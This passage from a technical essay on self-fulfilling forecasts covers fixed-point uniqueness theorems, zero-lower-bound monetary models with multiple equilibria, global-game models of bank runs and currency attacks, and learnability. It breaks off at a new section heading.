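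With one forecast, the sign of 1 minus the slope shows which way the curve crosses the diagonal. With several, the determinant of I − Df does the same job, where Df is the matrix of local slopes and I is the identity matrix. For the two towns, I − Df has 1s on the diagonal and −S′(p₂) and −S′(p₁) off it, so

det(I − Df) = 1 − S′(p₁)S′(p₂).

| Both forecasts (%) | Slope of S | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
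| 5.4 | 0.05 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 2.7 | −6.29 |
| 94.6 | 0.05 | 0.997 |

The sign of the determinant, +1 or −1, is the index of the fixed point. Here the indices are +1, −1 and +1, which add up to 1. McLennan (2016) explains in *The Index +1 Principle* that the indices add up to 1 whenever no fixed point is degenerate. In one dimension, this gives the rule that a single probability normally has an odd number of fixed points.

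The count follows from the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Poincaré-Hopf theorem* entry states for a smooth, compact region with an arrow at every point. If the arrows vary smoothly, vanish only at isolated points, and point outwards everywhere on the boundary, then the indices of the vanishing points add up to the region's Euler characteristic, which is 1 for a solid ball or box. For forecasts, the arrow at p is p − f(p), which vanishes exactly at the fixed points. It points outwards on the boundary if the outcomes there lie strictly inside the region. Probabilities fill a box, which isn't smooth because it has corners, but *Generalized Poincaré-Hopf Theorem for Compact Nonsmooth Regions* (Simsek, Ozdaglar and Acemoglu, 2007) extends the theorem to regions that aren't smooth.

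We can see why the total stays at 1 by starting with drivers who ignore the forecasts, so that both towns have a 90 percent risk whatever the ministry publishes. This response has one fixed point, and its determinant is 1 because all the slopes are zero. We then blend in the real response gradually, as (1 − t)·0.9 + t·S, with t rising from 0 to 1. Fixed points can't leave through the boundary, because the blended outcomes never reach it. New ones can appear only where the determinant is zero, and they normally appear in pairs whose determinants have opposite signs. In this example, there is a single fixed point until t reaches about 0.76. Two more then appear together, with both towns near 35 percent. As t rises to 1, one of them moves up to 50 percent and the other down to 5.4 percent.

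If the determinant is positive at every fixed point, there is exactly one fixed point. A developer can't prove uniqueness by checking the determinant at one fixed point, though. Any forecast that attracts nearby revisions has a positive determinant, because every eigenvalue λ of Df is below 1 in absolute value there and the determinant is the product of the factors 1 − λ. The indices of any other fixed points must then sum to zero, which happens if there are no others, but also if there are seven of each sign. Gauthier, Kehoe and Quintin computed all the equilibria of a small exchange economy with four consumers and four goods, and found 15. If none of them is degenerate, eight have index +1 and seven have index −1.

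McLennan argues that economists should take seriously only equilibria with index +1, because an equilibrium that is stable under any natural adjustment process has that index. This rule would exclude the fixed point at 50 percent in the petrol example but keep the other two.

An index of +1 also doesn't mean that repeated revision will reach a self-fulfilling forecast. If the ministry starts with 60 percent for one town and 40 percent for the other and revises both at once, the forecasts become 26 and 74, then 90 and 10, then 6 and 94. Each forecast then alternates forever between about 5 and 95 percent, and neither is ever close to right.

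### Kellogg's condition

Kellogg (1976), in *Uniqueness in the Schauder fixed point theorem*, found a condition for uniqueness that doesn't require knowing where the fixed points are. Talman (1978), in *A Note on Kellogg's Uniqueness Theorem for Fixed Points*, gives the exact statement. For finitely many forecasts, the theorem requires a bounded, convex, open set D and a continuous response f that maps the closure of D (D together with its boundary) into itself and has continuous derivatives inside D. If 1 is not an eigenvalue of the derivative matrix Df at any point of D, and no fixed point lies on the boundary, then f has exactly one fixed point.

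The proof uses the index count. The determinant of I − Df is zero exactly where 1 is an eigenvalue of Df, so under Kellogg's condition it is never zero. A continuous function that is never zero on a connected set can't change sign, so every fixed point has the same index. The indices add up to 1, so there is only one fixed point. Talman identifies the total of 1 as the crucial step and notes that it still holds if the response maps only the boundary back into the set.

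Kellogg's theorem can prove uniqueness where Banach's theorem does not apply. Suppose a city publishes a forecast p₁ of whether police will patrol a street and a forecast p₂ of whether there will be a burglary there. Patrols become more likely when the burglary forecast rises, and burglaries become less likely when the patrol forecast rises. If the resulting probabilities are f₁ = S(p₂) and f₂ = 1 − S(p₁), the determinant of I − Df is 1 + S′(p₁)S′(p₂), which is positive everywhere. The outcomes stay between 5 and 95 percent, so no fixed point lies on the boundary. By Kellogg's theorem, the only self-consistent pair is therefore 50 percent for both forecasts. Banach's theorem does not apply because the slopes reach 2.7 in size, so the response is not a contraction.

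Using the theorem requires knowing the derivatives everywhere in D, which usually means having a formula for the response. *Existence and Uniqueness of a Steady State for an OTC Market* (2014) has such a formula for a market in which investors trade several assets directly with one another, and shows from the equations that I − Df is invertible at every point.

Bandwagons can break the condition even when each person has very little influence. *Schooling Choice, Labour Market Matching, and Wages* (2018) applies Kellogg's theorem to people whose choices depend on one another's. Suppose there are n people, and raising the probability that one of them makes a certain choice raises the probability for each of the others by φ times as much. Then

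det(I − Df) = [1 − (n − 1)φ](1 + φ)ⁿ⁻¹.

This reaches zero when φ = 1/(n − 1). The critical value falls from 1 for two people to 0.01 for 101 people. A researcher measuring how strongly one person affects another could easily miss an effect that small, even though the combined effects are strong enough to allow a second equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't apply to responses with thresholds, because they are not continuous. This problem is easier to overlook, since a developer who checked only the slopes would see nothing wrong. For the startup investors with a 60 percent cutoff, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so 1 is never an eigenvalue where the derivative exists. Neither 0 nor 100 percent is a fixed point, yet there are two fixed points.

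### Responses that flatten as they rise

Kennan (2001), in *Uniqueness of Positive Fixed Points for Increasing Concave Functions on Rn*, replaced the condition on derivatives with one on shape. The response must be strictly increasing and strictly concave, so that each further rise in the forecasts adds less to the outcomes than the last. It must also satisfy f(0) = 0, and there must be one positive set of forecasts for which every outcome is above its forecast and another for which every outcome is below. Under these conditions, the response has exactly one positive fixed point. Kennan's simplest example is the square root, which has fixed points at 0 and 1, of which only 1 is positive.

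A related theorem removes zero altogether by assuming that every outcome is possible even if all the forecasts are zero. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives a short proof. Let u be the lowest fixed point and v the highest, which both exist because the response is increasing. Let λ be the largest number for which u ≥ λv in every component, so that u equals λv in at least one of them. If λ were below 1, then

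u = f(u) ≥ f(λv) ≥ λf(v) + (1 − λ)f(0) = λv + (1 − λ)f(0).

The first inequality holds because f is increasing, and the second because f is concave. Since f(0) is positive in every component, u would exceed λv in every component, which contradicts the choice of λ. So λ is 1, and the lowest and highest fixed points are the same.

*Economic Networks* (2022) attributes the result to Du and adds that revision converges to the fixed point from any starting point. It also relaxes the assumption about zero, requiring only that every forecast become positive after some number of revisions from zero. This would happen if only one town had a shortage risk of its own but the risk spread to all the others.

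A fixed point can be unique even if there is no limit on how steeply the towns respond to forecasts. Suppose the two towns respond according to f₁ = 0.01 + 0.9√p₂ and f₂ = 0.01 + 0.9√p₁. The slope has no upper limit near zero, so no Lipschitz constant exists, but the only fixed point is about 83 percent for both towns. If we remove the 1 percent floor, the forecasts come true at 81 percent and at zero. A ministry that had only published forecasts near 80 percent would have trouble telling whether the floor existed.

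The logistic curve S is concave only above 50 percent, because it gets steeper up to that point and then flattens. A bandwagon that starts slowly and then speeds up has the same shape, and a threshold is an extreme version of it. The theorem proves that any range from just above 50 to 100 percent contains exactly one fixed point, whereas the contraction argument worked only down to about 68 percent. The shape assumption extends the certified region almost to the next fixed point, but it can't rule out other fixed points below that region.

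*Economic Power in International Trade* models 4,000 linked outcomes with a concave response. Each outcome is the fraction of its orders that one industry in one country can fill after a sanction, which depends on the fractions its suppliers can fill. The paper's condition for avoiding collapse in the baseline model is that each producer's remaining inputs are worth a larger fraction of its usual inputs than the share of its costs that it normally spends on such inputs. Under this condition, if every supplier delivers the same tiny fraction of its orders, every delivery grows in the next round. The concave theorem then implies that there is exactly one equilibrium in which every supplier delivers something.

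Complete collapse is still an equilibrium, since a producer without inputs can't make anything to deliver. To calculate the effect of each sanction, the paper starts from full delivery and works downwards until the numbers stop changing. This search finds the equilibrium with the smallest losses, and for all 3,160 sanctions it stopped well short of collapse. Because it starts from full delivery, it would give the same results whether or not collapse was also an equilibrium.

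### Responses with a kink

A floor or ceiling puts a kink in the response, where it has no derivative. For one forecast with a single kink, we can work out exactly when this matters. Let x be the forecast measured from the kink, and let the outcome be c + ax below the kink and c + bx above it. The constant c is a shift that stands for everything else that affects the outcome. A fixed point satisfies

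(1 − a)x = c if x is negative, and (1 − b)x = c if x is positive.

If 1 − a and 1 − b are both positive, the left-hand side rises continuously from minus infinity to plus infinity, so there is exactly one solution for every c. If both are negative, it falls continuously from plus infinity to minus infinity, and there is again exactly one. If they have opposite signs, its graph is an upright or inverted V. A horizontal line can cross the V twice, touch only its tip, or miss it, so there can be two solutions, one, or none. With slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, a shift of −1 gives fixed points at −2 and 2, while a shift of +1 gives none.

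The interest-rate rule with a zero lower bound is an example of this. Plotted against inflation, the gap between the rule's rate and the rate that the Fisher equation requires has a slope of −1 below the kink and γ − 1 above it. For an active rule, γ − 1 is positive, so the graph is a V. With Taylor's numbers, the bottom of the V is below zero, and the gap is zero at two inflation rates, the target and the trap. If the normal nominal rate were negative, the whole V would lie above zero and there would be no steady state.

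Gourieroux, Laffont and Monfort (1980) generalised this to systems of linear equations whose coefficients switch between regimes depending on which inequalities hold. When the inequalities are independent of one another and the system doesn't jump when it switches, it has exactly one solution for every shift if and only if the determinant of its coefficient matrix has the same sign in every regime. Economists call this the coherency condition.

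Two linked forecasts with a floor at zero can be written as f₁ = max(0, b₁ + cp₂) and f₂ = max(0, b₂ + cp₁). The determinant of I − Df is 1 − c² where neither floor binds and 1 where one or both bind, so the coherency condition requires c to be between −1 and 1. If c is 2 and both constants, b₁ and b₂, are −1, the forecasts come true when both are 0 and when both are 1. If both constants are +1 instead, no pair of forecasts comes true. When the determinant changes sign between regions, a change in the constants can therefore leave a forecaster with more than one self-consistent answer in one month and none in the next.

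Ascari and Mavroeidis (2021), in *The unbearable lightness of equilibria in a low interest rate environment*, applied the condition to monetary models with the zero lower bound. Straight lines for supply and demand always cross unless they are parallel, but a line with a kink can miss the other one. In their simplest model, the real interest rate falls temporarily, and each period the low rate continues with probability p. The model always has a solution with a passive rule, but with an active rule it has one only if the fall isn't too large. With Taylor's numbers, periods of a year and p at 80 percent, their formula gives a limit of about 2.3 percentage points. Beyond that limit, no stable set of inflation expectations can come true.

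Many published models avoid having no equilibrium by assuming, often without saying so, that large bad shocks can't happen. Ascari and Mavroeidis show that these models then have several equilibria instead. When outside conditions can take k different values, people need an inflation forecast for each, and those k forecasts depend on one another. The interest rate can be zero or positive in each case, so there can be up to 2ᵏ equilibria, or 1,024 when k is 10. Inflation in each equilibrium depends only on current conditions, so none of them requires people to react to irrelevant signals.

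They also note that if a central bank can stimulate the economy by other means when its rate is at zero, such as by buying bonds, the kink becomes less sharp. Enough stimulus makes the determinants agree in sign again.

### Two paths back to the same target

The trap that Benhabib and colleagues found is a long-run outcome other than the target. Holden (2023), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions to Dynamic Models with Occasionally Binding Constraints*, showed that the zero lower bound can also create several paths that all end at the target. Each future period's interest rate is then one of the linked forecasts.

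Holden's example is a central bank that responds to last period's inflation as well as this period's. For one choice of numbers, with an inflation target of zero and a real rate of 2 percent, the rule is

Rₜ = max[0, 2 + 2πₜ − 0.75πₜ₋₁].

The Fisher equation requires Rₜ = 2 + πₜ₊₁. If inflation has been at zero, both of these paths satisfy the rule and the Fisher equation in every period:

| Period | Inflation, path 1 | Rate, path 1 | Inflation, path 2 | Rate, path 2 |
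|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.75 |

On the second path, people suddenly expect falling prices, the interest rate drops to zero for one period, and the gap between inflation and its target then halves each period. Everyone expects the economy to end up at the target, so a researcher who listed every steady state and ruled out the trap would still miss this path.

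In period 1 of the second path, the formula without the bound would give a rate of −6 percent, so the bound keeps the rate 6 points above the formula's. This has the same effect as deliberately tightening the rule by 6 points. Without the bound, each point of tightening would lower inflation so much that the actual rate would fall by a third of a point. Tightening by 6 points therefore lowers the rate by 2 points, from 2 percent to zero, where the bound provides the 6 points of tightening. People expect the lower inflation that this tightening causes, and their expectation pushes the formula's rate below zero, which makes the bound bind.

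Holden turns this into a general test for models that are linear apart from one bound. Let q be the path the interest rate would follow without the bound, and let yₜ be the amount by which the bound raises the rate above the formula in period t. The first column of a matrix M shows how the path of the rate responds to a one-point tightening now, the second column shows how it responds to news of a one-point tightening next period, and so on. The actual path is then q + My. Neither y nor q + My can be negative in any period, and at least one of them must be zero in each period, because the bound adds nothing when the rate is above it.

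As in retraining with a floor at zero, there is exactly one solution for every q if and only if the matrix, here M, is a P-matrix. This means that if we keep any set of rows and the same set of columns, the resulting matrix has a positive determinant. In the example above, the first entry of M is −1/3. That entry is itself one of these determinants, so M is not a P-matrix.

A matrix can also pass on every single period and fail on two together. Take an invented case with two periods:

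M = [1, −2; −2, 1] and q = (1, 1).

A tightening in either period raises the rate in that period by one point and lowers it in the other by two. Both diagonal entries are positive, but the determinant is 1 − 4 = −3. One solution is y = (0, 0), with a rate of 1 percent in both periods. Another is y = (1, 1), with a rate of zero in both. As with the two towns, testing each period separately wouldn't reveal the problem. If we replace both −2 entries with −0.5, the determinant is 0.75, M is a P-matrix, and only the first solution remains.

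To see why a P-matrix guarantees uniqueness, suppose there were two solutions, y and y′, and let z be the difference between them. In each period, zₜ(Mz)ₜ is the difference between the two values of y multiplied by the difference between the two interest rates. If the values of y differ, the larger one is positive, so its interest rate is zero and can't be the higher of the two. The product is therefore never positive. But if M is a P-matrix, the product is positive in at least one period whenever z is nonzero, so z must be zero and the two solutions are the same.

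### What price-level targeting rules out

The basic New Keynesian model, the standard three-equation model with sticky prices, passes Holden's test if the rule is active and the inflation target is zero, but only narrowly. M has zeros below the diagonal and the same number between 0 and 1 in every diagonal entry, so its determinant shrinks towards zero as M covers more periods. If the diagonal entry were 0.5, the determinant for 40 quarters would be about one trillionth. Holden proves that for a large enough M, an arbitrarily small change to a single entry can make the determinant negative.

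Small additions to the model produce multiple paths. A positive inflation target is enough, because differences between firms' prices then carry over from one period to the next. In the Smets–Wouters model, a larger model estimated on US data, M stops being a P-matrix once it covers nine quarters. Holden plots two paths for that model after identical shocks, most of which should expand the economy. Output and consumption soon grow on one path, while on the other the interest rate stays at zero for much longer and output, consumption and inflation fall. After some other combinations of shocks, the model has no path on which the interest rate leaves zero within 250 years.

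Holden's remedy is for the bank to respond to the level of prices as well as their rate of change. On the second path in the table, prices fall by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 percent and so on, ending up permanently 8 percent lower. A bank with a target for the price level would have to reverse that fall with higher inflation later. If people expect this, firms have less reason to cut prices now, and the jump to zero is no longer self-fulfilling. With a rule of this kind, M for the Smets–Wouters model is a P-matrix even when M covers 1,000 quarters.

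This result is strong, but it covers a restricted set of forecasts. Holden's test counts only paths on which the nominal interest rate leaves zero and the economy returns to a chosen steady state. It excludes paths that end in the trap. Holden cites evidence that people do expect such a return when a central bank targets inflation. In the simplest model, with a real rate of 2 percent, the trap survives price-level targeting. If prices fall by 2 percent every year forever, the Fisher equation gives a nominal rate of zero. The rule also gives zero, because the price level drops further below its target each year and the bank would like to make ever larger cuts. Price-level targeting therefore makes the path back to the target unique, but the economy can still end up in the trap.

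Checking every determinant is again impractical, since ten years of quarters would require about 1.1 trillion of them. Multiplicity is often easy to show, because a matrix that is not a P-matrix for a few periods is not one for any larger number either. For uniqueness, Holden uses simpler conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, and reports that simple tests for either multiplicity or uniqueness settle most cases. One condition for uniqueness is that the sum of all the products zₜ(Mz)ₜ is positive for every nonzero z, since at least one of the products must then be positive. A computer can check this quickly even for 1,000 quarters.

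## Public warnings of a bank run or currency attack

A bank can fail because its depositors expect it to fail. If each depositor expects the others to withdraw, each does better to withdraw too, and the bank collapses. If they all expect the others to stay, they stay and the bank survives. A forecast of either outcome would therefore come true if depositors believed it. Their response jumps from one outcome to the other as the forecast changes, so we can't bound its slope to rule out either forecast.

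In the 1990s, game theorists found a global argument that only one outcome is possible when people have slightly different information. A public forecast gives everyone the same information, and if it is accurate enough, more than one outcome becomes possible again.

### A bank that survives if people expect it to

Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, give a simple model of a bank run. Depositors who don't need their money yet can withdraw it, for a payoff of 0, or leave it in the bank, for a payoff of r − ℓ. Here r is the return on the bank's investments and ℓ is the share of these depositors who withdraw. Withdrawals lower the payoff from leaving money in the bank because the bank has to sell investments early at a loss.

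Suppose everyone knows r. Depositors withdraw if r is below 0 and stay if it is above 1, whatever the others do. Between 0 and 1, a full run and no run are both self-fulfilling. If r is 0.6, nobody withdraws when depositors believe a forecast that fewer than 60 percent will withdraw, and everybody withdraws when they believe a forecast above 60 percent. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent therefore both come true, and the slope is zero at each, as it was for the startup investors who shared a cutoff.

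A fixed exchange rate has the same weakness. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) models a government that defends its currency unless too many speculators sell it. A weak enough currency falls without any attack, and a strong enough one isn't worth attacking. Between these extremes the currency is "ripe for attack", and whether it falls depends on what speculators expect. By most accounts, the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had been in this state for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. A theory that allows both outcomes throughout those periods can't explain why the attacks came when they did.

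### Elimination from both ends

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied what happens when players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player sees them with a small private error.

In the bank's case, each depositor sees a private signal x, equal to r plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ = 0.1. Assume for now that depositors have no other information about r, so their best estimate of it is x.

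Depositors with signals below 0 expect a negative return, so they withdraw even if they think nobody else will. A depositor whose signal is exactly 0 expects a payoff of −0.5 or worse from leaving the money in, because half of the others probably have lower signals and will withdraw. This depositor withdraws too, and the same reasoning applies to signals between 0 and about 0.15.

Everyone can work this out, so everyone now expects withdrawals from all depositors with signals below 0.15. That makes withdrawing the better choice for signals up to 0.25, and so on. In general, if everyone with a signal below k withdraws, the next cutoff is the x that solves

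x = Φ((k − x)/(√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The right-hand side is the share of others that a depositor with signal x expects to have signals below k.

The same process works downwards from the highest signals. Depositors with signals above 1 stay whatever the others do, so staying is the better choice for those with signals a little below 1.

| Round | Everyone below this withdraws | Everyone above this stays |
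|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The two sequences meet at 0.5. A depositor whose signal is exactly at a shared cutoff expects half of the others to have lower signals and withdraw, so staying and withdrawing are equally good only if the cutoff is 0.5. This holds for any σ above zero, though the sequences take more rounds to meet when σ is smaller.

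Each value of r now has a single correct forecast of withdrawals. With σ at 0.1, 84 percent of depositors withdraw if r is 0.4, and 16 percent if r is 0.6. When everyone knew that r was 0.6, forecasts of 0 and 100 percent both came true, but now only a forecast of 16 percent does.

The remaining outcome isn't always the better one. If r is 0.3, nearly everyone withdraws, although they would all gain if everyone stayed. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions, only the "risk-dominant" outcome remains as the noise shrinks toward zero. In a symmetric game like this one, that means each player chooses the action that would be better if the other player were equally likely to choose either action.

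### What the argument needs instead of a slope bound

Elimination covers every possible strategy, including those far from the one people actually use. It resembles the earlier check that revises forecasts starting from both 0 and 100 percent, but here depositors work through the sequences mentally, so nobody has to publish an extreme forecast.

The proof works because withdrawing becomes more attractive as more people withdraw, and because there is only one cutoff at which a depositor is indifferent. The rule that gives each new cutoff is also a contraction in this example, but the proof doesn't use that fact. Morris and Shin prove uniqueness for currency attacks in the same way.

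The argument also requires that r can take extreme values, where depositors would make the same choice whatever the others did. If everyone knew that r was between 0.2 and 0.8, every depositor's choice would depend on what the others were expected to do, so neither sequence could start and both outcomes would be possible again. To use this argument, a forecaster would need evidence about very weak and very strong banks, including whether depositors there ignore what others are expected to do.

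Such remote cases matter even to a depositor who is sure the bank is sound. Morris and Shin explain this through what people know about one another's knowledge. Suppose a currency is certain to fall if its strength is below 20, signals are always within 1 point of the true strength, and every speculator's signal is 30. Everyone then knows that the currency isn't certain to fall. For everyone to know that everyone knows this, all the signals must be at least 23, and each further level of knowledge adds 2 points. The sixth level would require signals of at least 31, so the speculators don't reach it. However small the error in the signals, there is some level they can't reach, and this prevents them from coordinating perfectly on either outcome.

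Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended the result to more kinds of private error. They also showed that it still holds when there are "sunspots", public events unrelated to the currency that speculators might use to coordinate. A public forecast is more dangerous than a sunspot because it contains real information.

### How accurate a public forecast can be

*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) sets out the standard model. A currency of strength θ falls if the share of speculators who attack it is greater than θ. An attack costs each speculator c and pays 1 if it succeeds. Each speculator sees a private signal of θ with standard deviation σx, and all of them see a public forecast z with standard deviation σz.

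Suppose speculators attack if their private signal is below x*. The share who attack is then Φ((x* − θ)/σx), which falls as θ rises. The currency falls if its strength is below a threshold θ*, at which this share equals θ* itself, so

x* = θ* + σx·Φ⁻¹(θ*).

A speculator whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent, which requires the chance that the attack succeeds to equal its cost c. To calculate that chance, the speculator combines the private signal with the public forecast, weighting each by one over its variance. If c is one half, putting the two conditions together gives

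Φ⁻¹(θ*) = (σx/σz²)·(θ* − z).

The right-hand side is a straight line in θ* with slope σx/σz². The left-hand side is a rising curve whose slope is smallest at θ* = 0.5, where it is √(2π), or about 2.51. If the line is no steeper than that, it crosses the curve exactly once for every z. If it is steeper, it crosses three times for some values of z. A different cost moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The threshold is therefore unique for every public forecast if and only if

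σx ≤ √(2π)·σz².

With private noise of 0.5, σz² must be at least 0.199 for the equilibrium to be unique, so σz must be at least about 0.447. A more accurate public forecast can bring back multiple equilibria.

The table holds both private noise and the cost at 0.5, and its middle columns assume a public forecast of 0.50. Angeletos and Werning don't calculate crisis probabilities, but the probabilities follow from their model if the forecaster knows only z and publishes both z and the probability that the currency will fall.

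| Public noise σz | Possible thresholds | Self-consistent crisis probabilities (%) | Forecasts z that allow several thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 50 | none |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | none |
| 0.40 | 0.11, 0.50, 0.89 | 17, 50, 83 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.003, 0.50, 0.997 | 5, 50, 95 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

With public noise of 0.40, the forecaster could announce a 17, 50 or 83 percent chance of a crisis, and any of the three would prove correct if speculators used it to predict what the others would do. Elimination still rules out thresholds below 0.11 and above 0.89, but the two sequences stop at those values instead of meeting.

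A speculator at the cutoff for the threshold of 0.89 shows why they stop. This speculator's private signal is 1.49, which on its own suggests that the currency is too strong to fall, but combining it with the public forecast of 0.50 gives an estimate of 0.89. The speculator concludes that the private signal was probably too high and that most others have seen lower ones, and so expects about 85 percent of them to attack. Without a public forecast, the two sequences were forced together because a speculator at the cutoff would expect only half of the others to attack.

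Just past the limit, the forecast is unlikely to fall in the range that allows several thresholds. If the currency's true strength is 0.5, the chance is about 7 percent with public noise of 0.40 and about 43 percent with public noise of 0.30.

### Better forecasts, weaker proofs

A forecaster who averages independent observations needs only about 56 percent more of them to reduce the noise from 0.50 to 0.40. At the lower noise level, the proof that only one outcome is possible no longer applies, even though readers would reasonably call the reduction an improvement. As with the petrol ministry, the forecaster's accuracy record wouldn't show the change.

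Better private information, by contrast, can make the threshold unique again. With public noise of 0.40, this happens if private noise falls from 0.50 to 0.40. But improving both kinds of information equally doesn't preserve uniqueness, because the limit on private noise depends on the square of the public noise. There is one threshold when both noise levels are 0.50. If both fall to 0.25, private noise exceeds its new limit of 0.157, so several thresholds are possible.

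Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, found the same pattern when both public and private noise shrink towards zero. The equilibria of the game with known payoffs return if the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the private signal's variance. For example, if the private variance falls to a hundredth of its original value, the public variance has to fall to less than about a tenth of its own.

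Angeletos and Werning give an example that resembles a widely read predictor. A talk show picks N people at random and broadcasts their private signals to everyone. If each private signal has noise σx, the public signal has noise σx/√N, and several equilibria are possible whenever σx is below about 0.4N. Even with N = 1, private noise of 0.39 is small enough. An AI system that pools what its many users know and publishes the result would do much the same on a larger scale. It could count as a public signal even if it answered each person separately, as long as all of them knew the others were getting the same answer.

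People may also do less research of their own once they have a good forecast to read. With public noise of 0.50, a single threshold is guaranteed only if private noise is at most about 0.63. If speculators did less research and their private noise rose to 0.70, several thresholds would be possible even if the forecast stayed the same.

Public forecasts have a large effect even while the threshold is still unique. Suppose the forecast of the currency's strength drops from 0.50 to 0.49. With private noise of 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.51 if public noise is 0.60, to 0.54 if it is 0.50, and to 0.68 if it is 0.45. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, call this extra influence the publicity multiplier and show that it is largest just before multiple equilibria appear. They cite Michael Chwe's study of television advertising, which found that companies pay a premium for very large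 audiences when they sell products, such as beer or computers, that people prefer to buy if others do.

A central bank may still have reason to make public announcements. Morris and Shin (1998) recommended prominent ones to calm speculators who worry about one another's beliefs. The standard model supports this recommendation when the news is clearly good. With a public forecast of 0.80 and public noise of 0.40, the only threshold is below 0.01, so almost no currency would fall. An accurate forecast is a problem when it puts the currency in the middle of the range, because everyone then learns from it that the outcome depends on what the others do.

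### Prices and other objections

In a comment published with Morris and Shin's 2001 paper, Andrew Atkeson argued that the uniqueness proof would fail in the presence of markets, even without a forecaster. The proof assumes that people hold different beliefs about what will happen, but seeing the same asset prices makes their beliefs more alike. If depositors can tell from a bank's share price whether a run is coming, they can use the price instead of their own signals. Atkeson thought the theory might work for a crowd deciding whether to riot, because people in the crowd are unlikely to be following share prices, but he found it much less convincing for currency traders.

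Angeletos and Werning tested this objection by adding a market in which random changes in supply keep the price from revealing everything. In their basic version, the noise in the price is proportional to the square of the private noise, because better-informed traders respond more strongly to what they know. If, for example, σz = σx², private noise of 1 gives price noise of 1 and a unique threshold, while private noise of 0.5 gives price noise of 0.25 and several possible thresholds. More accurate private signals therefore destroy uniqueness in this model, whereas they guaranteed it when the public forecast had fixed accuracy. The same happens when people watch a noisy measure of how many others are attacking, as depositors do when they see queues on the news.

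This reversal depends on what determines the asset's payout. If the payout also varies for reasons unrelated to the currency, the price can never become very accurate. Several equilibria then exist only at intermediate levels of private noise, and very accurate private signals make the threshold unique again. If the payout depends on the attack itself, however, very accurate private signals bring back several equilibria.

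*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003) proves that only one outcome survives as the noise in players' private signals shrinks to zero. The result holds for any number of players and actions, if each player's incentive to choose a higher action grows when others choose higher actions. But which outcome survives may depend on the exact form of the noise, so two forecasters who both proved uniqueness could predict different outcomes if they assumed different forms of noise. *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024) finds that when players keep learning over time, the speed of their learning determines which outcome they reach in the limit. The standard global game is the special case in which players receive one signal and learn nothing more.

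The critical accuracy also depends on the payoffs. When private noise is 0.5, Morris and Shin's formula gives a critical level of forecast noise of about 0.41 for the bank run, compared with 0.447 for the currency attack. A forecast with noise of 0.43 would therefore be safe in the bank-run model but not in the currency-attack model.

The hardest practical problem is measuring the noise. In another comment on the 2001 paper, Hélène Rey pointed out that the condition depends on the absolute accuracy of both public and private information, so knowing their relative accuracy isn't enough. It is also unclear what private noise stands for. It could be inside information or differences in temperament that lead traders to read the same news differently. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this uncertainty about what the signals are in real life among the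 criticisms of their approach.

Rey also noted that the noise changes from one crisis to the next. Once people see what share of depositors withdrew, they can work out what r was. If r changes slowly, they begin the next period with much more accurate public information, and a bank that had only one possible outcome before may now have several.

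## Experiments on whether the unintended outcome is reached

Speculators in a global game work out the outcome by reasoning before anyone acts. Most people instead adjust their forecasts gradually as they see what happens. If such adjustment never led to a distant fixed point, a forecaster could ignore that point even though it exists. Some macroeconomists use this argument to defend their models against the low-inflation trap, and laboratory experiments have tested part of it.

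### Fixed points that people can learn

Suppose people forecast with the average of everything they have seen so far. If their forecast is some distance from a fixed point, the outcome is about b times as far from it, where b is the local slope. The outcome in round t enters the average with a weight of 1/t, so

new gap = old gap × [1 − (1 − b)/t].

The gap shrinks if b is below 1 and grows if b is above 1. Economists call a fixed point learnable, or E-stable, if b is below 1. With several linked forecasts, b is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes.

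When people average past outcomes, each new outcome moves their forecast less than the one before. Their forecasts therefore converge to the fixed point even where the curve falls too steeply for the petrol ministry's repeated revision to settle.

In the simple inflation model, the response function has a slope of 0.67 at the target and 1.6 at the trap, so people can learn the target but not the trap. The economist Bennett McCallum proposed learnability as a general way to choose among equilibria.

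Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2018) made a detailed case for this approach in *Does the New Keynesian Model Have a Uniqueness Problem?* In their model, a shock pushes the interest rate that the economy needs down to −2 percent, but the central bank can't cut below zero. The shock has a 75 percent chance of continuing each quarter. They found four equilibria. Two lead back to the inflation target once the shock ends, and two lead to permanent deflation. Each pair contains a mild slump and a severe one.

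For the pair that returns to the target, consumption falls by about 5 percent in the mild slump and 17 percent in the severe one. The choice between them matters for policy because an extra dollar of government spending raises output by about $2.24 in the mild slump but lowers it by about $0.35 in the severe one.

Only the mild slump that ends at the target is learnable. When Christiano and colleagues started people's beliefs slightly above those of the severe slump, the economy moved away from it and eventually reached the mild one. They concluded that multiple equilibria were not a serious problem for studying government spending at the zero lower bound.

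This conclusion is reasonable once all four equilibria have been found. But a test near the mild slump would give only the slope there. To know that the other three were unlearnable, the researchers first had to search for them across a wide range of inflation rates. The paper also reports in a footnote that beliefs starting slightly below the severe slump send inflation and consumption towards zero, so the severe slump matters as the boundary between recovery and collapse even if nobody can learn it.

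### Probabilities can have two learnable values

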